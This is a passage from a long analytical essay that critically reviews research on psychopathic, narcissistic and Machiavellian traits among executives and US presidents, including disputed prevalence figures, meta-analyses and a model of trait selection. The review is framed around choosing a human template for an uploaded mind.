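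The worst distortion came in 2012, when a finance magazine credited Hare with finding that 10% of people in financial services were psychopaths. The *Huffington Post* repeated the number for Wall Street, and an opinion article in the *New York Times* soon used it too. Language Log recounts that the psychologist John Grohol asked Hare about it. Hare replied that the 10% had not come from him or his colleagues, and that even the 4% could not be generalised to managers, chief executives or the financial industry. The *Times* then published a correction.

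### Has anyone repeated it?

No one appears to have repeated this study with the same checklist. When Sanz-García and colleagues searched the literature in June 2021, it was the only study they found that had used any version of the checklist to estimate how common psychopathy was among managers. Their other two workplace samples, including the one with a rate of 21%, relied on questionnaires. Palmen (2021), in *In Search of the Psychopathic Leader*, describes research on psychopathic leaders as limited and offers a theory of their personality instead of new PCL-R scores.

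People sometimes cite an earlier British study to support the 4% rate. In 2005 Belinda Board and Katarina Fritzon compared 39 senior managers with patients at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, and found that the managers scored higher on histrionic, narcissistic and compulsive traits. But as Fradera points out, the scales measured traits such as narcissism, not psychopathy itself, so the results cannot confirm that rate.

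A convincing repeat would need more managers, chosen at random, and at least two raters who scored them independently. With 800 managers, a rate of 4% would have an interval of roughly 3% to 6%, but the interviews alone would take 1,200 hours at 90 minutes each. The 12-item version would save some of that time. Getting companies to agree would be harder, since even Babiak's clients, who knew and trusted him, worried about what an outsider might find.

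## The claim that one chief executive in five is a psychopath

In September 2016, newspapers reported a much higher figure than Babiak's 4%. It came from a talk at a psychology congress in Melbourne by Nathan Brooks, a forensic psychologist finishing a doctorate at Bond University in Queensland. He reported that 21% of 261 people working in supply chain management (buying what a company needs) had clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits. He had worked with Katarina Fritzon, also at Bond, and Simon Croom, a professor of supply chain management at the University of San Diego.

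The congress organisers' press release, the Australian Psychological Society's *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*, described the 261 people in the sample as corporate professionals and did not mention chief executives. But it placed psychopathic traits in the "upper echelons" of business, and gave a range of 3% to 21% for the rate there. Journalists took the top of the range and applied it to chief executives. Agerholm (2016), in *One in five CEOs are psychopaths, new study finds*, referred to corporate bosses in one sentence and corporate professionals in the next. CBS News' *Where the psychopaths are* gave the result as the rate among CEOs. CBS also reversed Brooks's advice that companies judge a candidate's character before their skills, reporting that he wanted them to focus on skills instead of personality.

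### Who the 261 people were

The 2020 book *Corporate Psychopathy*, by Fritzon, Brooks and Croom, describes the sample as 161 men and 100 women with an average age of about 48. Roughly 220 were managers, senior executives or owners, 31 were senior buyers and 10 were buyers. This breakdown doesn't list chief executives separately. Some of the owners presumably ran their companies, but most people in purchasing manage a department or a budget. Brooks's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Manifestation of Psychopathic Personality Characteristics Across Populations*, gives $50 million as the most common budget. Most of the 261 therefore had real responsibility, but their scores can't show how common psychopathy is among chief executives.

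Reports disagree about where these people lived. HR Grapevine's *1 in 5 CEOs are psychopaths, claims report* (2016) calls them American, and so does CBS, but both relied on the same *Telegraph* article, so they count as one source. Sanz-García and colleagues list them as members of an Australian organisation. Procurious' trade article *Is Procurement Full Of Psychopaths?* calls the study a global survey. The study had researchers in both San Diego and Queensland, so any of these is plausible. Neither the press release nor the 2020 book's description of the sample gives a country, so the question remains open. The country matters less because there is no sign that the researchers drew the 261 at random from any country's managers.

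### What a T score of 65 means here

The 21% comes from a questionnaire, the PPI-R. Of the 261 people, 55 had a T score of 65 or more, the recommended clinical cut-off. If the group had been exactly like the reference sample, about 17 of them (6.7%) would have scored that high.

The observed rate of 21% is about three times the expected rate. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 17% to 26%, so chance in sampling can't explain the difference. A modestly higher average score would be enough to produce it. If scores follow a normal distribution with the usual spread, an average of 57 instead of 50 puts 21% of people above 65. With a cut-off of 70, which other researchers use for other questionnaires, the rate among the same people would have been about 10%.

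Brooks and the newspapers also compared the 21% with the rate in prisons. The 21% comes from a cut-off on a questionnaire and the prison rate from a cut-off on Hare's checklist, and the two methods agree poorly. In a fairer comparison in Brooks's thesis, where both groups had taken the PPI-R, the supply professionals scored higher on average than the questionnaire's reference sample of offenders. It seems more likely that PPI-R scores partly reflect something that managers have and many offenders lack than that supply professionals are more psychopathic than convicted criminals.

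### The dispute over boldness

The obvious candidate is fearless dominance, the part of the PPI-R that many psychologists call boldness. It covers social confidence, a taste for risk and calm under stress, all of which companies look for when they choose managers. The other two parts, self-centred impulsivity and coldheartedness, are much less welcome at work.

Psychologists disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy. Those who include it can cite Cleckley, whose list of features contains superficial charm and an absence of nervousness. They can also argue that boldness makes callousness dangerous, because a callous person who is anxious and awkward will achieve little. Their opponents reply that boldness is associated with emotional stability and good adjustment, and that many bold people are kind. Hare's checklist has items for charm and grandiosity but none for staying calm.

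Even if boldness is part of psychopathy, the total score can mislead, because high boldness can make up for a lack of callousness. A very confident person with ordinary scores for coldness and impulsivity can get the same total as someone who is cold and reckless but shy.

A simple model gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that boldness accounts for a third of the variance in total scores and is unrelated to the rest. Measured in standard deviations, the total is then

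total = 0.58 × boldness + 0.82 × everything else

The table shows how many people in a group would score above 65 if they were bolder than the reference sample but average in every other way.

| Group's average boldness, in standard deviations above the reference sample | Share above T 65 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 1.2 | 21% |

So boldness could produce the entire 21% only if the average supply professional were bolder than 88% of the reference sample, which seems unlikely. The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and his colleagues gave a short form of the PPI-R to 3,388 people and found that managers scored higher than non-managers. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, the difference was clearest for fearless dominance, but the correlations were modest. If managers are half a standard deviation bolder than other people, boldness would raise the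 rate from 6.7% to about 11%, and something else would have to explain the rest.

Brooks's own data show a similar pattern for boldness. For his thesis he gave the PPI-R to 115 members of the public, 44 offenders on probation or parole, and a business sample of 60 professionals and MBA students. The business sample was bolder than the public, while the offenders were more impulsive and self-centred. People with higher total scores also had lower empathy among the public and the offenders, but the relationship was not significant in the business sample. With 60 people he could have missed a real relationship, though he detected one among only 44 offenders. This is some evidence that a high score is less worrying in business people than in offenders.

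Brooks writes that the high rate among the 261 has no clear explanation and that nobody had replicated it. The sample was 62% male, which may have raised the rate, since men tend to score higher on psychopathy. Hard negotiators may also be more ruthless than most people. Publishing the 55 high scorers' results on each of the three parts would help to separate these explanations. It would also help anyone choosing a template to avoid cold candidates without needlessly rejecting calm ones.

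In the press release, Brooks hoped that businesses would adopt the team's new screening test, the Corporate Personality Inventory, which the team first tried on the 261 people. Its items include "I am a talented communicator". The 2020 book reports a correlation of 0.23 between the revised test and the PPI-R, so the two share only about 5% of their variance. A company that used the new test to find the sort of people described in the headline would mostly select other people.

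### Twelve per cent instead of twenty-one

In their 2020 book, the same researchers put published rates lower, at 3% to 12%, with the 12% coming from Croom's work with the PPI-R. Croom (2021) wrote in *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths*, an opinion article for *Fortune*, that psychopathy was up to 12 times as common among senior managers as in the general population.

That ratio comes from dividing a questionnaire rate by the familiar 1%, which is close to the rate researchers find with the checklist. If Croom used the same cut-off of 65, the questionnaire rate should be divided by 6.7% instead, which lowers the ratio from 12 to less than 2.

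The journal article *Personality differences and buyer-supplier relationships* (Croom, Fritzon and Brooks, 2021) reported on two samples of executives, one made up entirely of people in procurement. Psychopathy was related to seniority, whereas Babiak had found a correlation of only 0.02 between rank and the checklist score. Both results could be correct. If bold people get promoted, psychopathy will rise with rank on a test that counts boldness, but may not on one that mostly ignores it.

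### What the journal retracted, and why

*Crime Psychology Review* retracted a review article by Brooks and Fritzon, *Psychopathic personality characteristics amongst high functioning populations*. It did not retract the study behind the 21%, although people sometimes dismiss the figure on those grounds. The review article was published on 21 September 2016, about a week after the talk. It drew largely on the introduction to Brooks's thesis and repeated the claim that as many as one in five executives showed psychopathic traits.

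According to Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn research, another university complained to Fritzon in October 2016 that some sentences in the review resembled a passage in a doctoral thesis by one of its students. Fritzon had examined that thesis in March. She told the website that its pages had become mixed up with pages from Brooks's thesis, on her desk or in the print room, and that she had paraphrased the other student's account of an existing theory, believing it was Brooks's. She called this carelessness, apologised to the student and said that Brooks had done nothing wrong.

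In November, Fritzon asked the publisher to withdraw the article. Bond University's investigation ended in February 2017 and also recommended retraction. The retraction notice appeared on 16 June 2017 and gives no reason beyond the request from the authors and their institution. It is unclear whether the university looked specifically at plagiarism.

The data on the 261 appeared separately, in a chapter of an academic book (Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues, 2017, *Problem personalities in the workplace*). The complaint concerned borrowed wording in a summary of theory, so it has no bearing on whether 55 people scored above the cut-off. The reasons to doubt the headline are the sample and the measure.

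### Dutton's ranking of professions

Chief executives also came first in a ranking of professions by the British psychologist Kevin Dutton, which journalists often cite alongside the 21% figure. According to Sanz-García and colleagues, Dutton put Levenson's questionnaire online, and 5,400 people completed it and gave their profession. After chief executives, the highest scorers were lawyers, people in radio and television, salespeople and surgeons, followed by journalists, priests, police officers, chefs and civil servants. Care assistants, nurses and therapists scored lowest.

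Levenson's questionnaire has no separate scale for boldness, so this result avoids the main objection to the 21%. But a ranking doesn't show how common psychopathy is in any profession. The top profession may be far ahead of the tenth or barely ahead, and one would have come first even if the professions didn't really differ. CBS nevertheless presented the list as professions with higher-than-average rates of psychopaths.

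Small groups are also the most likely to end up at the top or bottom of such a list by chance. If 25 chief executives took part, their average T score would have a standard error of 2 points, so it could be 3 or 4 points too high, while the average for 400 teachers would rarely be off by more than 1. The respondents chose to take a psychopathy test and described their own jobs, and anyone who owns a one-person company can call themselves its chief executive. The list puts surgeons in the top ten and doctors in the bottom ten, which may reflect a real difference within medicine or may be due to chance.

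### Managers and patients at Broadmoor

Fritzon also co-wrote the study comparing managers with Broadmoor patients that people cite in support of Babiak's 4%. In *Disordered personalities at work*, Board and Fritzon (2005) gave 39 managers 162 true-or-false items that measure 11 personality disorders. They compared the answers with those of 1,085 male current and former Broadmoor patients and with published results for 475 ordinary psychiatric patients. The table gives average scores on five of the scales.

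| Scale | Managers | Broadmoor, "psychopathic disorder" | Broadmoor, mental illness | Psychiatric patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histrionic | 13.3 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| Narcissistic | 15.6 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Compulsive | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| Antisocial | 8.6 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| Paranoid | 5.8 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 8.6 |

Managers in this study outscored criminals by a statistically significant margin only on histrionic personality disorder, but writers who cite the study usually report that they outscored criminals on three disorders. On narcissism and compulsiveness, the managers scored about the same as the Broadmoor patients and slightly below the psychiatric patients, although Brooks's thesis states that they scored higher than every group.

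The histrionic result is large, but its meaning is less clear. Board and Fritzon associate the scale with superficial charm and manipulation. They also cite the psychologist Theodore Millon, who thought mild histrionic traits were much the same as the sociability that society encourages. Patients in a secure hospital have few chances to be sociable. The study had no comparison group of ordinary people in other jobs, so it can't show whether the managers were unusually histrionic or the patients were unusually withdrawn.

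The "psychopathic disorder" in the table was a legal category for detaining offenders, and Board and Fritzon warn readers not to confuse it with Cleckley's psychopathy. They recruited the 39 managers, all men, through business and personal contacts, and acknowledge that the sample is small.

### Six chief executives from fraud cases

Researchers at Vienna's business university, WU Vienna, used Hare's checklist to assess actual chief executives. The university's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* (2022) summarises the study, in which Günter Stahl, Milda Zilinskaite and Stephan Döring scored six men who had led companies through some of the largest corporate scandals on record: Jeffrey Skilling of Enron, Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom, Dennis Kozlowski of Tyco, Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers, Calisto Tanzi of Parmalat and Thomas Middelhoff of Arcandor. Courts convicted all of them except Fuld.

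All six scored above the population average on the PCL-R, but none reached the threshold for psychopathy. The researchers saw Machiavellian tendencies in all six and strong narcissism in two. They ruled out a personality disorder because they found no sign of such behaviour in childhood or adolescence, and the men's dark tendencies seemed confined to their work. They concluded that there was little truth in the cliché of the psychopathic businessman.

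Six people are too few to show how common psychopathy is among chief executives. If one in five were psychopaths, a random sample of six would include none about a quarter of the time. But Stahl and his colleagues picked these men because of the scandals. If half of all chief executives in such scandals were psychopaths, the chance of finding none in six would be under 2%.

The result is less reassuring for anyone choosing a mind to upload, because a callous man with an orderly life can score well below 30. All six of these men would have passed a screening for psychopathy, including the five whom courts later convicted.

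The Vienna researchers partly blame the companies, which had weak internal controls, badly designed incentives and top management teams under strong pressure to conform. In their view, weak safeguards encourage a chief executive's worst tendencies, and the chief executive then weakens the safeguards further. If they are right, good behaviour in a closely supervised job is weak evidence of how someone's copy would behave if nobody could stop it.

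## What the pooled studies of leadership show

To learn whether psychopathic traits help people become executives, researchers have to compare people who become leaders with people who don't, because counting psychopaths among executives can't show this. Individual studies of this kind often contradict one another, so psychologists have pooled them in meta-analyses. They distinguish leadership emergence, which means that other people see someone as a leader or give them a leading role, from leadership effectiveness, which is how well that person then guides a group towards its goals.

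### Psychopathy

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 independent samples. The outcomes included transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire their followers and help them develop. The table shows how each outcome correlated with psychopathic traits.

| Outcome | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Weakly positive | Weakly positive | Roughly zero |
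| Effectiveness | Weakly negative | Weakly positive | Negative |
| Transformational leadership | Moderately negative | Negative | Negative |

Psychopathic traits therefore seem to help men slightly to become leaders and to get good ratings as leaders. They don't help women become leaders, and women who have them get worse ratings. Harms calls this a double standard, in which men get away with behaviour that counts against women. That may be right, but the correlations don't prove it, because women with high scores may behave differently at work from men with the same scores, or the questionnaires may pick out a different kind of person among women. An experiment could test for a double standard by asking people to judge the same behaviour by a leader described as either a man or a woman.

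The link between psychopathy and leadership emergence also depends on how researchers measure emergence. According to *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, Landay's team found that psychopathy was linked to the number of leadership positions people had held, but not to their peers' ratings of them as informal leaders. People with psychopathic traits may be better at getting appointed than at winning over their colleagues. Some may also lie on questionnaires, overstating how many positions they have held.

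In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms write that people with psychopathic tendencies become business leaders slightly more often than others, but far less often than the media suggest. They add that employees strongly disliked such leaders. They are still concerned, because organisations evidently fail to screen out men with these traits.

### Narcissism

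The evidence on narcissism is more detailed. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) pooled 18 samples with 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and leadership emergence, after correcting for measurement error. Twelve of the samples consisted of undergraduates, and a typical study had students talk in a group with no appointed leader, then asked who had seemed like a leader. The correlation therefore mostly reflects whether narcissistic people look like leaders to people they have just met.

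The advantage may not last. The correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer, although the confidence intervals overlapped. In a 1998 study by Delroy Paulhus, groups met repeatedly over several weeks. Members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but as hostile, arrogant and cold by the end.

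Grijalva and colleagues then asked whether narcissists emerge as leaders because they are narcissistic or because they are outgoing. Narcissism correlated at 0.55 with extraversion, which an earlier meta-analysis had found to correlate at 0.33 with emergence. If extraversion were the only reason for the link, narcissism and emergence should correlate at

0.55 × 0.33 = 0.18

The actual figure was 0.16, so extraversion can account for the whole link between narcissism and emerging as a leader. Among equally extraverted people, narcissists were no more likely than others to emerge as leaders.

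Leaders may still be more narcissistic than other people, because a group that favours outgoing people will end up with more narcissists among its leaders even if nobody likes narcissism. Someone who picked a template for their confidence and presence would likewise risk picking a narcissist. Extraversion scales also measure assertiveness, which is close to the dominance that forms part of narcissism, so holding extraversion constant may remove some of the narcissism too.

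On average, narcissists were no better or worse at leading. Across 32 samples with 5,593 people, the correlation between narcissism and effectiveness was 0.03. It was 0.29 when leaders rated their own effectiveness, but 0.04 when their supervisors rated it. Grijalva's team estimated that the true correlation would lie between −0.15 and 0.20 in 80% of settings, so narcissism probably helps in some jobs and hurts in others.

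An average near zero could also arise if a moderate amount of narcissism helps and a large amount hurts. The researchers tested this in six samples totaling 1,713 working adults, whose supervisors had rated them as leaders. The narcissism scale came from a commercial personality test and had 14 true-or-false items, such as "If I were in charge I could get this country moving again." In all six samples, the curve relating narcissism to leadership ratings bent downwards at high scores, though the bend was statistically significant in only two. The pooled effect was significant but explained less than half a percent of the differences in ratings.

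### Machiavellianism

In 2025, Alexander Marbut, Harms and Marcus Credé published a meta-analysis of Machiavellian leaders, covering 163 samples and 510,925 people. *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they found no consistent relationship between Machiavellianism and reaching a leadership position, looking like a leader or being effective. Marbut says bosses and co-workers were as likely to consider Machiavellians effective leaders as they were other people.

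Leaders' Machiavellianism explained nearly half of the variance in how good followers found their relationship with the leader (a correlation of about −0.7) and more than a quarter of the variance in abusive supervision (a correlation of at least 0.5). Followers of Machiavellian leaders were also less satisfied with their jobs and more burnt out.

Correlations this large are unusual, and the method may have inflated some of them because the meta-analysis relied heavily on subjective measures. If an unhappy follower rates both how Machiavellian the boss is and how badly the boss treats people, the two ratings will agree partly because the same person gave both. But even if the true correlations are half as large, they are far stronger than any link between Machiavellianism and success. Marbut adds that peers and supervisors tend not to know how vicious the worst cases are, and recommends interviewing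 subordinates and guaranteeing them anonymity.

Machiavellian leaders who had been in their organisations for a long time tended to look more ethical to others, which goes against the idea that time exposes such leaders. The researchers suggest that these leaders may have changed their organisations' norms or persuaded people to share their worldview. If so, a long record of good ratings is less reassuring when the candidate had the power to shape what the raters thought was normal.

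The three meta-analyses are not fully independent, because Harms co-wrote all of them and Credé co-wrote two. Decisions about which studies to include and what counts as emergence could have influenced all three in the same way.

### Job performance

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (2012), O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues pooled 245 samples of employees in general, with 43,907 people in total, and found that job performance was consistently worse among those higher in Machiavellianism or psychopathy.

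Lenke Roth and Ute-Christine Klehe have since updated the evidence on psychopathy, using 166 samples with 49,350 people from research published between 2008 and 2024. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* that people with more psychopathic traits did their tasks less well, gave colleagues less voluntary help, and did more deliberate harm, such as bullying or sabotage. Most of this came from secondary psychopathy, the impulsive and hostile side, while primary psychopathy, the cold and calculating side, had smaller effects.

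Employers who promote on performance will therefore tend to hold back impulsive people much more than callous people with good self-control. Althaus and Baumann considered the second group more dangerous. Roth and Klehe also found that the effects of psychopathy varied with a person's age, time in the organisation and level in the hierarchy, so results for ordinary employees may not carry over to senior management.

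### What a small correlation does at the extreme

In a press release from Iowa State University, where Credé worked, the researchers behind the psychopathy meta-analysis called headlines about psychopathic chief executives overblown. But they warned that people with psychopathic tendencies can land management jobs at a "quite dramatic" rate where organisations don't screen for these traits. Both statements can be true, because a correlation that makes little difference for the average person can make a much larger difference to who is found at the extremes.

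Suppose that a trait and people's propensity to become leaders are both normally distributed, with a correlation of *r*, and that the 1% of people with the highest propensity become leaders. If *r* is zero, 1% of those leaders have more of the trait than 99% of the public.

To be above the public's 99th percentile, a person must be at least 2.33 standard deviations above the average. For a leader whose propensity is *L* standard deviations above average, the chance of this is

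chance = 1 − Φ((2.33 − *rL*) / √(1 − *r*²))

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. The term *rL* is the trait level we would expect in that leader, and the square root is the remaining spread around that level. The exact answer is the average of this chance over all the leaders, but using their average propensity, 2.67, gives nearly the same result.

If *r* is 0.20, the average leader is 0.53 standard deviations above the public average on the trait. Leaders' scores have a standard deviation of 0.98, so the threshold is about 1.83 of their standard deviations above their average. If their scores are normally distributed, 3.4% of leaders are above the threshold. If *r* is 0.07, the average leader is 0.19 standard deviations above the public average, and the share above the threshold is 1.6%.

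The table gives the exact shares for several correlations and different definitions of a leader. The correlation of 0.16 is the one Grijalva and colleagues found for narcissism.

| Correlation | Leaders are the top 10% | Leaders are the top 1% | Leaders are the top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.07 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.16 | 1.9% | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 0.20 | 2.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

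A correlation of 0.20 explains only 4% of the variance in who becomes a leader, yet it more than triples the share of extreme scorers among the top 1%. This is close to the popular claim that psychopathy is three or four times as common among managers. The effect is stronger for rarer levels of a trait. With the same correlation, people in the public's top 0.1% are 4.6 times as common among these leaders as in the public. Even in the bottom right cell of the table, though, 94% of leaders score below the public's 99th percentile.

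The published correlations may be too low for the formula, which needs the correlation with an underlying propensity. A survey may record only whether each person is a leader, which weakens the correlation because someone who just missed a promotion is counted the same as someone who could never have got one. If 10% of the people in a survey are leaders, the measured correlation will be about 0.58 times the underlying one, so a measured 0.07 would mean an underlying 0.12. If only 1% are leaders, the factor is 0.27 and the underlying correlation is 0.26. The share of the top 1% above the trait threshold would then be 4.6% instead of 1.6%. This correction doesn't apply to most of the narcissism studies, because their raters scored people on a scale.

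The formula could instead overstate how many extreme scorers reach the top, if they lose the advantage that moderate scorers have. Landay and colleagues found that the relationship curved slightly but consistently for all their leadership outcomes. In their summary, Landay and Harms suggest that some boldness helps a leader make difficult decisions, while too much recklessness and nastiness does harm.

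We also don't know whether the correlations hold for the most powerful positions. Grijalva's six samples of working adults came from ordinary employers such as a bank, a postal service and a manufacturer. The right-hand column of the table is based on the assumption that the qualities that make someone a supervisor also make someone a head of government or the chief executive of a huge company. Babiak's correlation of only 0.02 between psychopathy and rank is a reason for doubt, though his sample was small.

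The result also depends on which part of psychopathy is considered. In Lilienfeld's survey, *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, the total psychopathy score correlated at 0.13 with the number of leadership positions a person had held. The correlation was 0.15 for boldness but only 0.05 for coldheartedness. With these two correlations, the formula implies that 2.6% of the top 1% would be extremely bold and 1.4% extremely coldhearted. The true shares could be higher, since a count of past positions is a crude measure of propensity to lead.

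### Do the traits bring power, or does power bring the traits?

Leaders might also score higher because working as a manager increases people's psychopathic traits, a possibility the British Psychological Society raised in its summary of Lilienfeld's survey. A survey that tests everyone once can't rule this out. To find out, researchers need to test the same people before and after they gain power.

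Wille, Hofmans and colleagues (2019), in *Climbing the corporate ladder and within-person changes in narcissism*, tested a group of highly educated professionals three times over 22 years, starting at about age 22. People whose narcissism rose more over that time also tended to rise further in their organisations. When the researchers examined which change came first, they found more support for narcissism predicting later promotion than for promotion predicting later changes in narcissism. The people who rose furthest early in their careers showed less growth in narcissism afterwards.

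Narcissism could lead to promotion because narcissists seek out jobs with status and because the people hiring for those jobs may prefer them. Wille and colleagues cite evidence that narcissists do well in job interviews, and that narcissistic chief executives tend to favour other narcissists when filling top positions. *Narcissists are more likely to gain power at work* (Ellwood, 2021) describes a study in which narcissistic employees felt more powerful in their jobs and their supervisors rated them as more suitable for promotion. They seem to have gained an advantage by behaving as though they were already in charge.

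In a more recent study, Christian Jordan and Nikhila Mahadevan surveyed 528 Canadian students three times, two weeks apart, and found effects in both directions. Dolan (2026) reports in *Status fuels narcissism and narcissism fuels the chase for status* that students who became more grandiose than usual later wanted more status and felt they had more of it. Students who felt they had gained status later became more grandiose. Grandiosity tended to fall when students felt liked and accepted.

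This may be compatible with the 22-year study. A student's sense of being admired can change within weeks, while a promotion brings formal authority and perhaps harder work and more criticism. Jordan calls the student findings preliminary because different measures of narcissism gave somewhat different results and nobody checked whether the students had the status they claimed. The 22-year study is better evidence about who reaches high positions because it followed real careers. But its three tests in 22 years left long gaps in which narcissism and rank could have influenced each other several times.

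Before-and-after comparisons can mislead too if people begin to change before they are promoted. Eva Asselmann, Jule Specht and Elke Holst followed the personalities of executives from five years before promotion to five years after it. According to Adlershof's *First risk-prone, then self-confident*, they found significant changes before the promotion. A test given a year before promotion would have missed part of the change. The study concerned ordinary traits such as willingness to take risks, so it doesn't show how dark traits develop.

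Together, these studies suggest that narcissism helps people rise, and there is weaker evidence that status then makes them more narcissistic. None of the studies tested whether power makes people more psychopathic or Machiavellian.

The direction of causation matters for choosing a template. If dark traits help people gain power, powerful people are a worse group to choose from than the public, and testing candidates could help. But if having power increases those traits, a candidate could pass every test and the copy could still change later. Wille and colleagues similarly write that if promotion increased narcissism, employers would need to keep monitoring people after promoting them as well as screening them beforehand. The small or negative effects of an ordinary promotion are little reassurance, because nobody in these studies gained anything close to the power that an uploaded mind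 might have.

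## Politicians rated by experts and by themselves

The correlations between dark traits and leadership come mostly from students and ordinary employees, so they may not hold for heads of government. Because hardly any head of government would fill in a psychopathy questionnaire, and most American presidents are dead, psychologists have asked biographers and other experts to answer on the presidents' behalf.

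### How biographers' answers became psychopathy scores

Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer recruited 121 biographers, journalists and scholars, who each answered 596 questions about a president they had studied. Some rated more than one, which gave 177 ratings of the presidents up to George W. Bush. The average president had about four raters, but six had only one. The experts described each president's character in the five years before he took office, to keep his record as president from influencing the ratings.

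The questionnaire included an observer's version of the NEO PI-R, the test of 30 ordinary traits that the Spanish team later used to compare definitions of psychopathy. Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012), in *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, used the experts' answers to estimate four psychopathy scores for each of 42 presidents. For two of the scores they took formulas from an earlier study, in which every trait has a weight:

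estimated fearless dominance = *c* + *w*₁ × trait 1 + *w*₂ × trait 2 + … + *w*₃₀ × trait 30

The earlier researchers chose the weights that best reproduced people's scores on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, and their estimates explained 68% to 79% of the variance in those scores. A similar formula estimates self-centred impulsivity, formerly called impulsive antisociality.

The other two scores stand for Factor 1 (interpersonal and affective) and Factor 2 (lifestyle and antisocial) of Hare's checklist. Other psychologists had used theory to decide which of the 30 traits belonged to each factor. Factor 1 mainly reflects low agreeableness, and Factor 2 reflects low agreeableness and low conscientiousness.

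So no expert was asked whether a president was a psychopath. A biographer who described a young politician as assertive and calm unknowingly raised the politician's score for fearless dominance.

### Presidents compared with the public

Watts, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism*, used the same ratings to estimate grandiose and vulnerable narcissism. They scored each type by adding up the traits that correlate with it at 0.3 or more in other research. Assertiveness and low modesty count towards the grandiose score, while self-consciousness and distrust count towards the vulnerable one. The team also estimated narcissistic personality disorder from specialists' descriptions of a typical case.

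Both teams compared the presidents with the test's reference sample of the public. The table shows how many standard deviations the presidents' average was above the public's, and how strongly two experts' ratings of the same president correlated.

| Estimated score | Presidents' average above the public's | Agreement between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fearless dominance | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Impulsive antisociality | 0.06 | 0.34 |
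| Checklist Factor 1 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Checklist Factor 2 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Grandiose narcissism | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Vulnerable narcissism | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Narcissistic personality disorder | 1.05 | 0.53 |

The presidents differed more from the public on Factor 1 than on boldness, though boldness got more attention. Lilienfeld's team counts Factor 1 among the adaptive, or at least less harmful, parts of psychopathy. That description is too favorable, because Factor 1 includes callousness and manipulation. Althaus and Baumann consider high Factor 1 scores with ordinary Factor 2 scores the most dangerous combination, and the average president leaned toward it.

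This is weak evidence, however, because experts agreed less on Factor 1 than on any other score. The correlation between two raters was 0.31, so the average of four raters has a reliability of only about 0.64, and the score of a president with one rater has a reliability of only 0.31. A shared prejudice about ambitious politicians would also push the presidents' average up or down, though disagreement alone would not.

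The comparison with the public is also inexact. The test's observer version is meant for relatives, friends and others who know the person well, but most of the experts knew their president from documents. All 42 presidents were men, who tend to score higher on these traits. The published differences are measured in units of the spread among presidents, so if presidents resemble one another more than members of the public do, the differences would look smaller in units of the public's spread.

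### Greatness and misconduct

To see which traits went with success, Lilienfeld and colleagues used several polls of historians, including the television network C-SPAN's poll of 62 and Siena College's poll of 238. Presidents with higher fearless dominance got better ratings for overall performance, persuading the public, handling crises and working with Congress. The effects were small, with fearless dominance mostly explaining 3% to 6% of the variance in ratings. The other three psychopathy scores were almost unrelated to judged performance.

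The pattern reversed for misconduct. Fearless dominance was unrelated to it, while the other three scores were associated with impeachment resolutions in Congress and with a worse record of bullying, cheating, affairs and abuse of power. The link with the worse record is partly an artifact of the method, because the same experts rated each president's traits and conduct, and a biographer with a low opinion of a president would have rated him worse on both.

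Impeachment is a matter of public record, but few presidents have come close to it. When Lilienfeld's team counted only those who were impeached or about to be, they had three cases. Their footnote lists Jackson, Nixon and Clinton, but the House impeached Andrew Johnson, not Andrew Jackson. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, one of the three cases in that analysis is wrong.

The third part of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, coldheartedness, appears only in a footnote. It was unrelated to most ratings of performance, but colder presidents were rated lower on pursuing equal justice and on ability to compromise. The researchers don't report whether presidents were colder than the public, which someone choosing a template would most want to know.

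Watts and colleagues found that presidents who scored high on grandiose narcissism were more persuasive, pushed through more new programmes and were more likely to win the popular vote, but also behaved less ethically and faced more impeachment resolutions. Controlling for extraversion removed nearly all the links with success, while controlling for agreeableness removed the links with misconduct instead. As in the pooled studies of leadership, the useful part of narcissism seems to be extraversion, which people can have without being narcissists.

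Grandiose narcissism may also affect decisions about war. Harden used the same expert ratings for 19 presidents since 1897, according to a review of dark traits in politicians (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025, *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates*). The three rated most narcissistic, Theodore Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, started about half of the disputes with other countries. Two of them governed during the Vietnam War, so circumstances may explain some of this.

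Historians' ratings of presidential greatness are a strange measure. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton calculated that being assassinated adds about as much to a president's reputation as five years in office. He can predict the ratings fairly well from years served, years of war, war heroism, intellect, scandals and assassination. When Lilienfeld's team controlled for these factors, fearless dominance no longer predicted overall performance, though it still predicted persuasiveness and crisis management. It was also unrelated to ratings of integrity and moral authority. A reputation for greatness therefore does little to help choose someone whose copy could be trusted with power.

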